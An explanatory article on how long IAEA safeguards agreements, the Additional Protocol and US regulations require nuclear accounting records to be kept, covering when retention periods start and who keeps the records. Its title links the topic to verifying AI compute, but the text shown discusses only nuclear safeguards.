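# Record retention rules in nuclear safeguards agreements, and what they offer for verifying AI compute

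## How nuclear safeguards use records

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an independent intergovernmental organisation founded by a treaty, the Statute, which entered into force in 1957. One of its tasks is to apply safeguards, which are measures to verify that states do not divert nuclear material (in practice uranium, plutonium and thorium) to weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards.

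Much of safeguards work is bookkeeping. The operator of a plant measures its nuclear material and records the results, the state uses those records to prepare reports, and IAEA inspectors compare both with what they find in the plant. Inspectors can weigh the material present during a visit, but they depend heavily on records to learn what was there the previous summer or what a reactor produced ten years earlier. Designers of verification schemes for AI look to this system because an international body has long used operators' own records to check how states use a technology with both civil and military applications.

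### The state signs, the operator keeps the books

A state's obligation to accept IAEA inspection depends on its consent, which it usually gives by concluding a treaty called a safeguards agreement, as Rockwood (2013) explains in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*. Joining the IAEA does not by itself oblige a state to accept inspection, and a state outside the IAEA can accept it. No court has jurisdiction over disputes about what a safeguards agreement means, so the agreements provide for binding arbitration. If a state breaks its agreement, the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of member states, can report it to the United Nations Security Council.

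A comprehensive safeguards agreement binds the state, not the company that runs a fuel plant. The state must set up a national system of accounting for and control of nuclear material, through which it requires operators to measure, record and report. It enforces these requirements with licences, national inspections and penalties. In some regions a shared authority, such as Euratom in the European Union, takes on part of the state's role. A record-keeping rule in the agreement therefore normally reaches the operator through a law, regulation or licence condition. If the operator throws the records away, the state has to answer to the IAEA.

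### Three kinds of agreement

The oldest kind of safeguards agreement is the item-specific agreement, which follows a 1960s IAEA document called INFCIRC/66. It covers only the items it lists, such as a reactor that one state has sold to another, the reactor's fuel, and the plutonium it makes. A second reactor next door, built without foreign help, can be entirely outside the agreement. The state promises not to use the listed items for any military purpose, including submarine propulsion.

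A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in all peaceful nuclear activities in the state, wherever it came from. It follows the model in INFCIRC/153, which IAEA member states negotiated at the start of the 1970s to implement the NPT. It prohibits fewer uses than the item-specific agreements do. The state may not use the material for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, but the agreement allows naval propulsion, with a procedure for removing the material from safeguards while the navy uses it. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT have similar voluntary agreements, under which each offers some or all of its civil material and plants and the IAEA chooses which to inspect.

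A state can adopt the Additional Protocol only as an addition to a safeguards agreement. The two then form a single text, and the protocol prevails if they conflict. The IAEA's Board approved the model protocol, INFCIRC/540, in May 1997. The protocol gives the IAEA information about the whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste, about related research, and about the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. It also gives inspectors short-notice access to all buildings on a nuclear site and lets them collect environmental samples outside declared locations to look for traces of unreported activity.

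The record-keeping rules in the two kinds of agreement differ mainly in what the records must cover. An item-specific agreement requires records for the items it lists, while a comprehensive agreement requires them for every place that holds the state's safeguarded material, which makes it possible to compare one plant's records with another's.

### One drum of uranium

Suppose a plant fills a drum with uranium dioxide powder, the raw material of reactor fuel, and ships it to a factory that makes fuel rods. The uranium is enriched to 4 per cent, so 4 kg of every 100 kg is the isotope uranium-235. The definitions below come from the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), which has no legal status but quotes the model comprehensive agreement for most accounting terms. The figures are invented, except for one example from the glossary.

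The shipper weighs the powder and finds 113.4 kg. A laboratory analyses a sample, and the plant uses the result to calculate that the drum holds 100 kg of uranium, including 4 kg of uranium-235. The scale reading, the laboratory result and the factor for converting powder weight to uranium weight are *source data*, which are recorded during measurement or calibration and used to derive the quantity of material. The calculated weights, 100 kg and 4 kg, are *batch data*, which the books show in grams. A batch is a portion of material that a single set of measurements describes, in this case the powder in the drum.

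Both plants keep records for each *material balance area*, an area where the operator can determine how much material enters and leaves and, when necessary, how much is inside. The fuel factory would be one such area if its staff measured each drum at the gate and could stop work once a year to measure the material inside. Large plants often have several.

When the drum leaves, the shipper enters the transfer in its *accounting records*, the ledger of inventory changes, measurement results used for the physical inventory, and adjustments and corrections. "One drum, 100 kg uranium, shipped 4 May" is an accounting record. An operator who later finds a mistake must record a correction that identifies the earlier entry, not just overwrite it. The *operating records* hold the plant data behind the ledger, such as the calibration history of the scale used to weigh the drum. For a reactor, they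 show how much heat it produced over a given period, which matters because the plutonium formed in the fuel depends on how long the reactor ran and at what power.

At the factory, the receiver measures the drum again and gets 95 kg. The 5 kg gap (the glossary's example) is the *shipper/receiver difference*. One of the scales may be off, the two laboratories may have analysed dissimilar samples, or somebody may have removed uranium on the way. The difference alone doesn't show which of these happened, but the source data from both sides can help explain it.

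Once a year, let us say, the factory takes a *physical inventory*: it adds up the measured or estimated quantity of everything on hand. It then compares this with the *book inventory*, the last physical inventory plus all recorded increases and minus all recorded decreases since. The remainder is *material unaccounted for* (MUF), book inventory minus physical inventory. With invented totals for the rest of the factory, the year looks like this:

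| Line of the material balance | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Physical inventory at the start | 1,000 |
| Increases (the drum, at the shipper's figure) | + 100 |
| Decreases (fuel shipped out) | − 400 |
| Book inventory at the end | 700 |
| Shipper/receiver difference | − 5 |
| Adjusted book inventory | 695 |
| Physical inventory at the end | 693 |
| Material unaccounted for | 2 |

The separate line for the shipper/receiver difference keeps the missing 5 kg from being counted again as a loss inside the factory. The remaining 2 kg is not evidence of theft, because some MUF is normal in a plant that handles powders and liquids. No measurement is exact, and material sticks in pipes and filters. In a store where staff only count sealed items, MUF should be zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation.

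The significance of a 2 kg MUF depends on the material. The IAEA measures it against the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. For plutonium this is 8 kg, so a MUF of 2 kg in a plutonium plant would be a quarter of a significant quantity. For uranium below 20 per cent enrichment it is 75 kg of contained uranium-235. The factory's 2 kg contains 80 grams of uranium-235, about a thousandth of a significant quantity.

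### From the ledger to the inspector

The factory passes its figures to the national authority, and the state reports to the IAEA. An inventory change report, which would include the drum, is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurred. A material balance report, which has lines much like those in the table and lists every batch on hand, is due within 30 days of the physical inventory. The IAEA uses these reports to keep its own inventory of the state's material, and twice a year it sends the state a statement of what the books should show.

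The reports contain less information than the records. For each batch, they give its identity and the batch data. Under the model agreement, the plant's own records must also contain the source data. The operating records also stay at the plant, and the report includes only short notes that draw on them to explain changes. The IAEA may therefore hold a 1985 report that lists a drum as containing 100 kg, while the scale reading that could confirm or contradict the figure exists only in the operator's archive, if it still exists. Retention periods matter because once the operator destroys its records, the totals survive elsewhere but nobody can check them against the original measurements.

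At the plant, inspectors work in the opposite direction, from the report back towards the measurement. According to the IAEA, they examine the accounting and operating records, reconcile the two, update the book inventory, and compare the plant's records with the state's reports. They then check the material itself by counting, weighing, sampling and measuring its radiation, and compare the amount they find with the updated book inventory.

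Two sets of records are harder to falsify than one. The IAEA glossary lists overstating shipments, understating receipts or production, and presenting false operating data among the methods of concealment. An operator might also conceal a theft within the material unaccounted for (MUF) or the shipper/receiver difference, where it would look like measurement error. If the operator enters a false shipment in the ledger, the weighing log, the laboratory book and the receiving plant's entry all have to match it for as long as anyone can consult them. A state that controls both plants and both laboratories could still make the records match, which is one reason inspectors take their own measurements.

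### Correct and complete

A state's declaration may be incorrect, because material it lists is missing or not as stated, or incomplete, because the state has material it did not list. When a comprehensive agreement enters into force, the state sends the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material. According to Rockwood, the IAEA checks that report for both problems.

Inspectors had concentrated on declared material at declared plants. The discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq, signs of undeclared plutonium in North Korea, and South Africa's decision to give up its weapons and join the NPT drew attention to material that states might not have declared. In February 1992 the Board of Governors affirmed that comprehensive agreements give the IAEA the right and the obligation to verify that declarations are complete as well as correct.

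The two tests require records of very different ages. To check that this year's balance is correct, an inspector mostly needs the entries since the last physical inventory and the calibrations behind them, so a few years of records are usually enough. Checking that a declaration is complete can require much older records. Suppose a reactor ran from 1975 to 1990 in a state whose comprehensive agreement entered into force in 1992. The state declares 10 kg of separated plutonium, and inspectors weigh it and find 10 kg, so the declaration is correct. But if the reactor's power records and the records of the plant that processed its fuel together imply that the state separated 14 kg, then 4 kg is missing from the declaration. Those records are up to seventeen years old when the agreement enters into force, and before then the agreement did not oblige anyone to keep them.

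Records alone cannot prove that a state's declarations are complete. An undeclared plant may keep good records, but inspectors don't know to ask for them. Old operating records help when a plant is known and its past output is in doubt. To find an undeclared plant, the IAEA needs other means, such as the wider access and environmental sampling of the Additional Protocol.

### How long, from when, and by whom

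Three questions apply to every rule on keeping such records, and to every dispute in which old records mattered: how long must the record be kept, what event starts that period, and who must keep it?

The model comprehensive agreement sets a minimum retention period of five years, but how long an operator must keep a record depends on when that period starts. Suppose our drum reaches the factory in 2020 and leaves in 2032. If the five years run from the ledger entry for its arrival, the operator may discard the entry and the measurements behind it in 2025, seven years before the drum leaves. If they run from the drum's departure, the operator must keep the same records until 2037.

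The third question matters because the parties hold records in different detail. The IAEA has the reports, the national authority may have somewhat more, and the operator has the scale readings and operating data. Operators also close plants, merge and go bankrupt, so a rule that names only the operator needs a provision for who takes over the archive.

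## The five-year clause in the model comprehensive safeguards agreement

INFCIRC/153 is a list of 116 numbered paragraphs from which the IAEA and a state draft their agreement. Paragraphs 51 to 58 deal with records. Paragraph 53, the retention clause, is a single sentence stating that "the records shall be retained for at least five years", and the neighbouring paragraphs define the records. The detailed procedures that the IAEA and the state negotiate afterwards can settle much of what the clause leaves open, and they also make the IAEA's right to ask questions about old reports depend on the retention period.

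### What the records must contain

The IAEA model agreement requires the state to arrange for records to be kept for each material balance area (paragraph 51). The Subsidiary Arrangements, which are detailed procedures agreed under the main agreement, must describe these records. The state must also help inspectors examine them, particularly if they are in a language other than English, French, Russian or Spanish (paragraph 52).

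After the five-year clause, paragraph 54 divides the records into accounting records, for all safeguarded material, and operating records, for facilities that contain such material. A facility is a reactor, a fuel-cycle plant, a separate store, or any other location that customarily uses more than one *effective kilogram* of nuclear material. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, effective kilograms equal the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. At 4 per cent enrichment the multiplier is 0.04², or 0.0016, so 625 kg of uranium makes one effective kilogram. A university laboratory with a few kilograms of this uranium must therefore keep accounting records, but paragraph 54 does not require it to keep operating records. Paragraph 55 requires the measurements behind the records to meet the latest international standards or equal them in quality.

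Paragraphs 56 and 57 set out the requirements for accounting records. The records must make it possible to work out the book inventory at any time. An *adjustment* is an entry for a shipper/receiver difference or for material unaccounted for (MUF), while a *correction* fixes a mistake or substitutes a better measurement. For each batch in a physical inventory or inventory change, the records must identify the material and give batch data and source data. They must account for uranium, thorium and plutonium separately. They must also give the date of each inventory change and, where relevant, the areas that the material left and entered.

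Paragraph 58 lists the operating records. They include the operating data the plant used to establish changes in the quantity and composition of its material, the calibration of tanks and instruments, and the results of sampling and analysis. They also include the plant's quality-control procedures for measurement and its estimates of random and systematic error. The remaining records describe the steps staff took to prepare and carry out a physical inventory and to find the cause and size of any accidental or unmeasured loss.

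The error estimates matter more than their place in the list suggests, because the IAEA's technical conclusion for each area states the MUF over a period, with limits of accuracy (paragraph 30). The fuel factory's 2 kg of MUF is unremarkable if measurement error over the year could plausibly reach 3 kg. If the error could reach only half a kilogram, someone has to explain the rest. The operating records contain the evidence for that judgement.

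### Five years from when?

Paragraph 53 does not say when the five years begin, so it is unclear whether the factory must keep the drum's records until 2025 or 2037. On the most literal reading, the period begins when the operator makes the record, which gives 2025. One could also argue that it should begin at the physical inventory that closes the material balance, because until then nobody has checked the entry against the material. If that inventory took place in March 2021, the operator would have to keep the entry until March 2026. A state that wants to do the minimum will choose the literal reading, and the IAEA has little basis in paragraph 53 alone to object.

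For material that is still on site, paragraph 57 gives the IAEA a better argument, because it requires source data for every batch in every physical inventory. Suppose the factory seals the drum in 2020 and then only counts it at each annual inventory, relying on the original weight. The inventory record for 2027 must still show source data for the drum, and the only source data are the weighing and the laboratory result from 2020. On this reading, the operator has to carry those figures forward every year, and the last inventory before the drum leaves would preserve them until about 2037. The argument covers the scale reading, but not necessarily the scale's full calibration history or the error estimates, which are operating records that no annual inventory renews.

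Waste is a harder case because it can leave the book inventory while staying on the site. An operator may store sludge that it considers unrecoverable for the time being and record it as *retained waste*, which INFCIRC/153 classes as a decrease in inventory. The annual listing may then no longer renew the sludge's measurement data. Five years after the entry, the literal reading would let the operator discard the only measurement of what the container holds. The IAEA could reply that paragraph 54 calls for accounting records of all material under safeguards, and that safeguards on the sludge continue until the IAEA determines that nobody can practicably recover the uranium. That argument is reasonable, but a sentence in the agreement stating when the five years begin would make it unnecessary.

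The clause doesn't specify the form of storage either. Paper originals, photocopies and computer files all seem to satisfy it. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979), which concerned safeguards in the United Kingdom, already provided for accounting reports to the IAEA on magnetic tape. An operator that kept its own records on tape for five years, but scrapped the only machine that could read them in the second year, would technically comply with paragraph 53. But the records would be unreadable, and the state would have trouble meeting its duty under paragraph 52 to facilitate their examination.

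Paragraph 53 also does not specify who must keep the records. Together with paragraph 51, it leaves the state responsible, so if the operator goes bankrupt in the third year, the state has to find someone to keep them for the remaining two.

### What a Facility Attachment can settle

The IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017), a template that still contains many pages dated March 1974, has a general part for the whole country and a separate Facility Attachment for each facility. The parties can use these attachments to fill the gaps in paragraph 53. Under paragraph 46 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA examines each facility's design information partly to establish the facility's "records and reports requirements" and the procedures for evaluating the records. The results then go into the Subsidiary Arrangements.

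For the fuel factory, an Attachment could require the operator to keep all records of a batch, including calibrations, until five years after the batch leaves the site. It could treat waste separately and name the office that takes over the archive if the plant closes. The words "at least" in paragraph 53 allow any longer period. A shorter period would be hard to justify, because the Subsidiary Arrangements specify how to apply the agreement's procedures and do not amend them.

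The form and place of storage can be settled at the same level of detail. The design questionnaire from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation already covers both in part by asking operators to describe how they correct their operating and accounting records and where they preserve them. The IAEA also has a general ground for asking for more, because its *Contents, Format and Structure of Reports to the Agency* (2017) commits the state to a system of records and reports that lets the IAEA do its work, including audits, efficiently and effectively. A five-year archive is hard to reconcile with that commitment if a plant stores sealed material for thirty years.

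An Attachment is also easier to change than the agreement. The IAEA and the state can amend it by exchanging notes. Paragraph 47 of INFCIRC/153 provides for the IAEA to re-examine design information when operating conditions or safeguards technology change. The parties could lengthen the retention period when a plant stops processing material and becomes a storage facility.

However, all of this requires the state's consent. A state that objects to a long retention period could cite paragraph 8, which limits the IAEA to the minimum information it needs, though keeping a record is a lighter burden than handing it over. The operator may also have only the five-year clause to follow at first, until the Subsidiary Arrangements come into force, which the parties should try to achieve within 90 days of the agreement. The state then has to make the Attachment binding on the plant under national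 law. In the United States, for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this by amending the plant's licence under its *Facility attachments* rule.

### How far back the IAEA can ask questions

Under paragraph 69 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA can ask a state to amplify or clarify any report, insofar as this is relevant to safeguards. The paragraph sets no time limit, but a note under Code 3.5 of the model Subsidiary Arrangements does. According to the note, which has a reference to paragraph 53 in the margin, the IAEA may make such requests "as long as the relevant records are retained, as specified in the Attachment concerned".

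The reason is probably that a state can hardly clarify a figure after the operator has thrown away the measurement behind it. The retention rule therefore also limits the IAEA's right to an explanation. Suppose that in 2028 the IAEA notices that the shipping plant's laboratory book lists 104 kg for the drum, while the factory's 2020 report lists 100 kg. If the factory's Attachment sets five years from the ledger entry, the state can decline to discuss the old report. If it sets five years from the drum's departure, then until 2037 the state must reply within 30 days of any request. For special reports, which cover matters such as suspected losses of material, the state must reply immediately or as soon as possible.

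If an operator keeps a laboratory book for twenty years when the Attachment requires only five, the note's wording leaves it unclear how long the IAEA can ask about it. The first half of the phrase suggests that the IAEA can ask for all twenty years, because the relevant record still exists, while the second half suggests that its right to ask ends after five. This gives a state that wants to avoid questions a reason to have the operator destroy the book as soon as that is permitted, even though keeping it would cost almost nothing.

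The British draft of 1979 contains nearly the same note, so the link between retention and the right to ask questions was in at least one negotiated text as well as in the template. The negotiators changed other terms and allowed 60 days instead of 30 for the regular accounting reports. The European Commission described the draft as having the same structure as the arrangements already in place for the Community's seven members without nuclear weapons.

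The note matters most for the initial report, on which the IAEA builds its inventory of the state's material. INFCIRC/153 classes the initial report as an accounting report, so the note appears to cover it. If a state's agreement entered into force in 1992, the five years from the date of the report would end in 1997. After that, the state could refuse to clarify the report, even though the IAEA would keep using the inventory built on it for as long as the state remained a party to the NPT.

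### Whether special inspections escape the limit

Inspectors on a routine visit have access to agreed points in the plant and to the records the state maintains under paragraphs 51 to 58. A logbook the operator has kept longer than the rules require is arguably not one of these records, so a state could refuse to show it.

The IAEA can get around this with a *special inspection*. Paragraph 73 allows one if the IAEA considers that its information, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, is not adequate to fulfil its responsibilities. It can cover information or locations beyond the routine ones, and INFCIRC/153 sets no age limit on the information. An inspector could ask for a reactor's power log from twenty years earlier, or for the notes of a laboratory that closed before the agreement began.

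Paragraph 77 slows the IAEA's use of its right to additional access, because the IAEA must first consult the state and obtain its agreement. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board of Governors and to arbitration. If the Board decides that action is essential and urgent to verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, it can call on the state to act before the dispute is settled (paragraph 18).

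The limit on what inspectors may ask to see does not apply to special inspections, but inspectors still cannot recover a record that the operator has lawfully destroyed. If the operator destroyed the relevant power log after five years, the state has broken no retention rule, and the inspector has only physical evidence and the records that other people happened to keep.

The state may still be in difficulty, because paragraph 19 lets the Board act if it finds that the IAEA is unable to verify that there has been no diversion, even if it doesn't find that diversion took place. The measures open to the Board include a report to the United Nations Security Council. The Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, and old operating records are one of the few things the state could use to do so. A careful state therefore has a reason to keep records well beyond the legal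 minimum, while the note under Code 3.5 creates an opposing incentive. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on whether the state expects the old records to help it.

### Five years beside the routine deadlines

Five years is more than enough time for the ordinary cycle of reports and inspections. The table shows one year of accounting for the drum, using the time limits in the model Subsidiary Arrangements and invented dates for the events in the plant.

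| Step | Time limit | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Factory records the drum's arrival | | 6 May 2020 |
| State sends the inventory change report | 30 days after the end of the month | 30 June 2020 |
| IAEA sends its half-yearly inventory statement | 3 months after 30 June | 30 September 2020 |
| Factory takes its physical inventory and the IAEA verifies it | | 10 March 2021 |
| State sends the material balance report | 30 days after the inventory | 9 April 2021 |
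| IAEA states its conclusions | 60 days after the end of the month of verification, unless the Attachment sets another date | 30 May 2021 |
| State gives notice if it disagrees | 30 days after receipt | 29 June 2021 |
| Operator may discard the arrival record, on the literal reading | 5 years after the entry | 6 May 2025 |

The routine work on the drum takes less than fourteen months, and the record is kept for nearly four more years. The extra time allows for late reports, a disputed laboratory result, or a transfer that the shipping and receiving plants reported differently. The IAEA sends a list of unmatched transfers with its half-yearly statement, so a mismatch should be found within months. Inspectors who notice something odd in one year's balance can also look back at three or four earlier balances.

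The margin is adequate for problems found through the accounting cycle, but some problems are not found that way. A small bias in one instrument may stay within the error limits every year and become visible only when someone adds up ten or fifteen balances. Checking whether a declaration is complete can also require much older records, as in the earlier example of the reactor that started up in 1975. For these purposes, a record is as useful in its sixth year as in its second, and the reporting deadlines are no reason to discard it.

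### Two years in the older system

*The Agency's Safeguards System* (IAEA, 1968), the second revision of INFCIRC/66, contains an earlier version of the model agreement's retention clause in paragraphs 33 to 36. The state must arrange for records to be kept of its principal nuclear facilities and of all safeguarded material outside them. It must also help inspectors examine any records that are not in a working language of the Board of Governors. The records consist of accounting and operating records, as in the model agreement, and the operator must keep all of them for "at least two years". The clause does not specify what event starts the two years, and the negotiators of INFCIRC/153 did not specify one either when they lengthened the period.

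The older document has no counterpart to the detailed lists in paragraphs 55 to 58. The state proposes a system of records for each facility early enough for the IAEA to review it before record-keeping begins, and the two then agree on it. They could include a longer retention period in that system, much as later negotiators could in a Facility Attachment. The document binds a state only to the extent that a safeguards agreement incorporates it. A state that later concludes a comprehensive agreement can have the older safeguards suspended while the new agreement is in force.

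Two years looks like a short time to keep records when a material's history can decide whether safeguards apply to it. Under the IAEA rules of 1968, plutonium is generally subject to safeguards if it was made in a safeguarded reactor or from safeguarded fuel. In a state with one safeguarded reactor and one unsafeguarded reactor, the legal status of a batch of plutonium depends on records of where it came from for as long as the plutonium exists. A comprehensive agreement covers all material in peaceful use whatever its origin, so it depends less on records of origin, yet it requires the operator to keep records for longer.

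The change from two years to five happened in a committee that the Board of Governors set up in April 1970, a month after the NPT entered into force. *The History of the Starting Point* (Vestergaard, 2016) reports that about 50 member states sent representatives and that the committee held 82 sessions between June 1970 and March 1971. The committee had to work quickly because 63 states without nuclear weapons had ratified the treaty by 5 March 1971, and most of them had to conclude safeguards agreements by the end of February 1972 (IAEA, 1971).

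INFCIRC/153 gives no reason for choosing five years or for lengthening the earlier period. If the delegates discussed one, it may appear in the committee's records or in the detailed review of the negotiations that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency released in 1996. According to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997), that review was finished in 1984 and then classified. Five years fits a system of annual balances because it spans about five of them, but this doesn't show that anyone chose it for that reason. The model agreement's text also doesn't show whether the delegates considered material that stays on one site for thirty years.

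## What the Additional Protocol adds on records

The Additional Protocol of 1997 lets inspectors examine records that the model agreement does not cover, some of them at places that hold no nuclear material. It does not require anyone to keep those records. Its text also contains no rule that operators keep records for five years, although people sometimes describe it that way.

### No retention period of its own

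None of the eighteen articles of the model protocol, INFCIRC/540, sets a period for keeping records, as reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Its two annexes list activities and equipment. The articles of the protocol that thirteen European Union states signed, published as the Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Republic of Austria* (1998), set no period either. At the end of 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force.

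The mistake probably comes from Article 1, which applies the underlying safeguards agreement to the protocol wherever its provisions are relevant and compatible. The protocol prevails in a conflict, but it contains no rule on retention, so there is no conflict. The five-year minimum in paragraph 53 of INFCIRC/153 still applies to the records that the agreement already requires, including the fuel factory's ledger, whether or not the state has a protocol.

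The IAEA could argue that the five-year clause is relevant to the production and shipping records the protocol mentions, and therefore applies to them under Article 1. A state could reasonably reply that a retention period needs a duty to keep records in the first place. The clause governs only the records that the state must arrange to have kept for each material balance area. A machine shop with no uranium has no material balance area, and the protocol does not require it to create any records.

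### What a state must declare

Article 2 lists the information a state gives the IAEA. It includes:

- research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, if the government funds, authorises or controls it
- the use of every building on a nuclear site, with a map
- the scale of operations at places that do the work listed in Annex I, such as making rotor tubes for centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium)
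- uranium mines, plants that concentrate uranium or thorium, and larger stocks of either material not yet pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment
- nuclear material exempted from safeguards, and certain waste on which safeguards have ended
- exports of the equipment and non-nuclear material listed in Annex II
- approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

For private research on enrichment, reprocessing or certain waste, the state only has to make every reasonable effort to find out and report.

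Most of the first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force. The state updates it by 15 May each year for the previous calendar year, and reports exports within 60 days of the end of each quarter. The declaration is much less detailed than a material balance report. The state gives each mine's estimated capacity but only a national total for current production, unless the IAEA asks about a particular mine. Article 2 states in three places that the information does not require detailed nuclear material accountancy.

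The state must also amplify or clarify anything it has declared if the IAEA asks and the point is relevant to safeguards. The model agreement contains a similar duty, but the protocol does not make it depend on whether the records still exist, as the note under Code 3.5 does, so the IAEA could ask in 2030 about a declaration covering 2012. The IAEA can also ask a state to confirm that it imported equipment that another state reported exporting, and the importing state has 60 days to answer. No article limits the age of the shipment, though the purchase record needed to answer may no longer exist.

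### Which records, at which locations

Visits under the protocol are called *complementary access*. Article 4 bars the IAEA from using them to verify the declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors cannot tour every declared workshop each year and audit its books. The protocol specifies the permitted purposes and activities for each type of location.

| Location | Purpose of a visit | Records open to examination | Other activities |
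|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site | Check selectively for undeclared material and activities | None listed | Observation, environmental samples, radiation measurements, seals |
| Decommissioned plant | Confirm that it is decommissioned | None listed | The same |
| Mines and concentration plants, declared stocks of unpurified uranium or thorium, exempted material, waste no longer under safeguards | Check selectively for undeclared material and activities | Records of the material's quantity, origin and disposition | Observation, counting, measuring and sampling of the material, environmental samples |
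| Declared research, manufacturing and import locations outside a site, and places the IAEA thinks may be related to a site | Resolve a question or an inconsistency | Production and shipping records relevant to safeguards | Observation, environmental samples, radiation measurements |
| Any other location the IAEA names | Resolve a question or an inconsistency | None listed | Environmental samples, then observation and radiation measurements if the samples do not settle the matter |

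The protocol's treatment of a workshop's records depends, oddly, on where the workshop is. Article 18 defines a site to include buildings on it where a declared manufacturing activity takes place. If a workshop making rotor tubes is inside the fence of an enrichment plant, the protocol gives inspectors access to the building but does not list its production records among the things they may examine. It would list the production and shipping records if the same workshop were five kilometres down the road.

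Old operating records matter most when someone needs to work out what a closed plant once produced, as the disputes of the early 1990s that led to the protocol showed. The protocol lets inspectors enter a decommissioned plant to take swabs, but it does not cover the plant's old records.

These omissions have exceptions. On a working site, inspectors can still see the accounting and operating records for nuclear material during inspections under the safeguards agreement. The protocol also allows "other objective measures" if they are technically feasible, the Board has agreed to their use, and the state has been consulted. At a location in the last row of the table, these measures need the state's agreement.

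Records of origin and disposition have a different problem, which is that inspectors may need them after the operator is free to discard them. Suppose a reprocessing plant fills a drum with high-level waste that contains a little plutonium, and the IAEA later agrees that nobody can practicably recover it. Safeguards on the drum then end, and so does the argument that the operator must carry the drum's measurement data forward. Under the protocol, however, the state must still report when it moves the drum, and must give 180 days' notice before processing it further. Inspectors may then ask where the plutonium came from and how much there was, perhaps twenty years after the operator was free to discard the records.

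### A record that nobody had to keep

The gap is widest for manufacturing. Suppose a state declares that the workshop outside the fence made 2,000 rotor tubes in 2021. In 2027 the IAEA learns that the workshop bought enough carbon fibre in 2021 to make 3,000. The explanation may be innocent, such as a high reject rate or a large stock of unused fibre, but the workshop could also have made another 1,000 tubes that are now in an undeclared enrichment plant.

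The IAEA would normally ask the state first, because Article 4 requires it to let the state clarify an inconsistency before it requests access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the access. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons, and sends inspectors to examine the production and shipping records. The workshop's manager then explains that the firm discarded its 2021 dispatch notes in 2023. Neither the firm nor the state has broken the protocol. The firm may have kept invoices for tax or warranty purposes, but that depends on national laws written for other reasons.

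Physical evidence is of little help at the workshop. An inspector who doubts an old weighing at the fuel factory can often weigh the drum again, but the workshop's tubes left years ago. If they never touched uranium there, environmental samples from the workshop will show nothing unusual. The dispatch notes were the best evidence of how many tubes went to each destination.

The IAEA can still keep the question open when a record is missing. Article 4 only prevents it from drawing a conclusion before the state has had an opportunity to explain, so the state can remain under suspicion without being in breach. This gives an honest state some reason to have records kept, but a state that diverted the tubes is much better off under suspicion than with a dispatch note showing where they were sent.

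The parties could set a retention period in Subsidiary Arrangements, which Article 13 allows for specifying how the protocol's measures apply. A period for records that inspectors may examine arguably qualifies. A reluctant state could fairly object that this is a new obligation, since the protocol only gives inspectors access to whatever records exist. A state can avoid this dispute by setting the period in its own law.

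### The American three-year rule

The United States did this in regulations published in October 2008, about two months before its own protocol entered into force. The regulations are Part 786 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Department of Commerce administers them. The government's online edition of the code (eCFR, *Records and Recordkeeping*) still listed the part in August 2026.

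The text reproduced by CustomsMobile requires anyone who must submit a report or correspondence under the regulations to keep, for three years, all the supporting material used to prepare it. The three years run from the date the report was due or the date it was submitted, whichever is later. If a firm's report on 2024 was due on 31 January 2025 and the firm sent it on 10 February, it must keep the supporting papers until 10 February 2028. The firm must therefore keep a production sheet from January 2024 for about four years, and one from December 2024 for a little over three.

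This is better drafted than paragraph 53 in one respect, because it names the event that starts the retention period and the person responsible. The regulations are also much more specific about form. Records must be at the location or accessible from it when an IAEA team visits. Copies may replace originals, but a copying system must preserve the first image, log every change with its author and time, and prevent anyone from altering that information afterwards. The firm must supply the equipment and, if necessary, the staff to find and read a record when BIS asks, so an operator who scrapped the only working tape drive would clearly be in breach of these rules.

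Once BIS or another authorised US agency requests a record, even informally, nobody may destroy it without that agency's written permission. This matters because, under the protocol's clarification procedure, a state learns which records interest the IAEA before inspectors arrive. But the rule applies only after a US agency makes a request, so records the IAEA asks about are not protected until the US government passes the question on.

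The retention rule is weak because it covers only material used to prepare the report. The report must give the scale of a workshop's operations, which a firm might estimate from the number of machines and their usual output. The firm would then have to keep the estimate but could discard its dispatch notes, even though inspectors may examine production and shipping records. Using the notes to prepare the report would not have helped in the rotor-tube example. The firm would have filed its report on 2021 in early 2022, so the retention period would have ended in early 2025, two years before the IAEA's request.

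A three-year retention period may be tolerable for the United States because little depends on the records. The NPT allows the country to have nuclear weapons, and the US protocol excludes activities of direct national security significance. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) says the IAEA had little to discover in the United States. In a state that has promised not to build weapons, losing the same record could matter, so copying the American period would be unwise.

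### Why the negotiators kept access narrow

The IAEA based its argument for more information and access largely on Iraq's secret weapons programme, which Iraq had run while its comprehensive agreement was in force. In a brochure on the strengthened system, the IAEA explained that it could take some of the new measures under existing agreements but needed additional legal authority for others. Manufacturing and trade information was useful because the IAEA could compare it with reports from other states. It might then notice early if a country bought centrifuge parts before it had any uranium to enrich.

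States would accept this only within limits. The IAEA recorded that when the Board of Governors discussed a draft in March 1996, some members thought it a reasonable balance, while others still disagreed about several of the measures that needed new authority. In June the Board set up a committee to draft the protocol, hoping that precise wording would reconcile individual states' concerns with effective safeguards. The committee met 55 times during 1996 and 1997, according to an American account published by the Acronym Institute. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) devotes a volume to the major issues behind the text, and any debate about retention would belong there.

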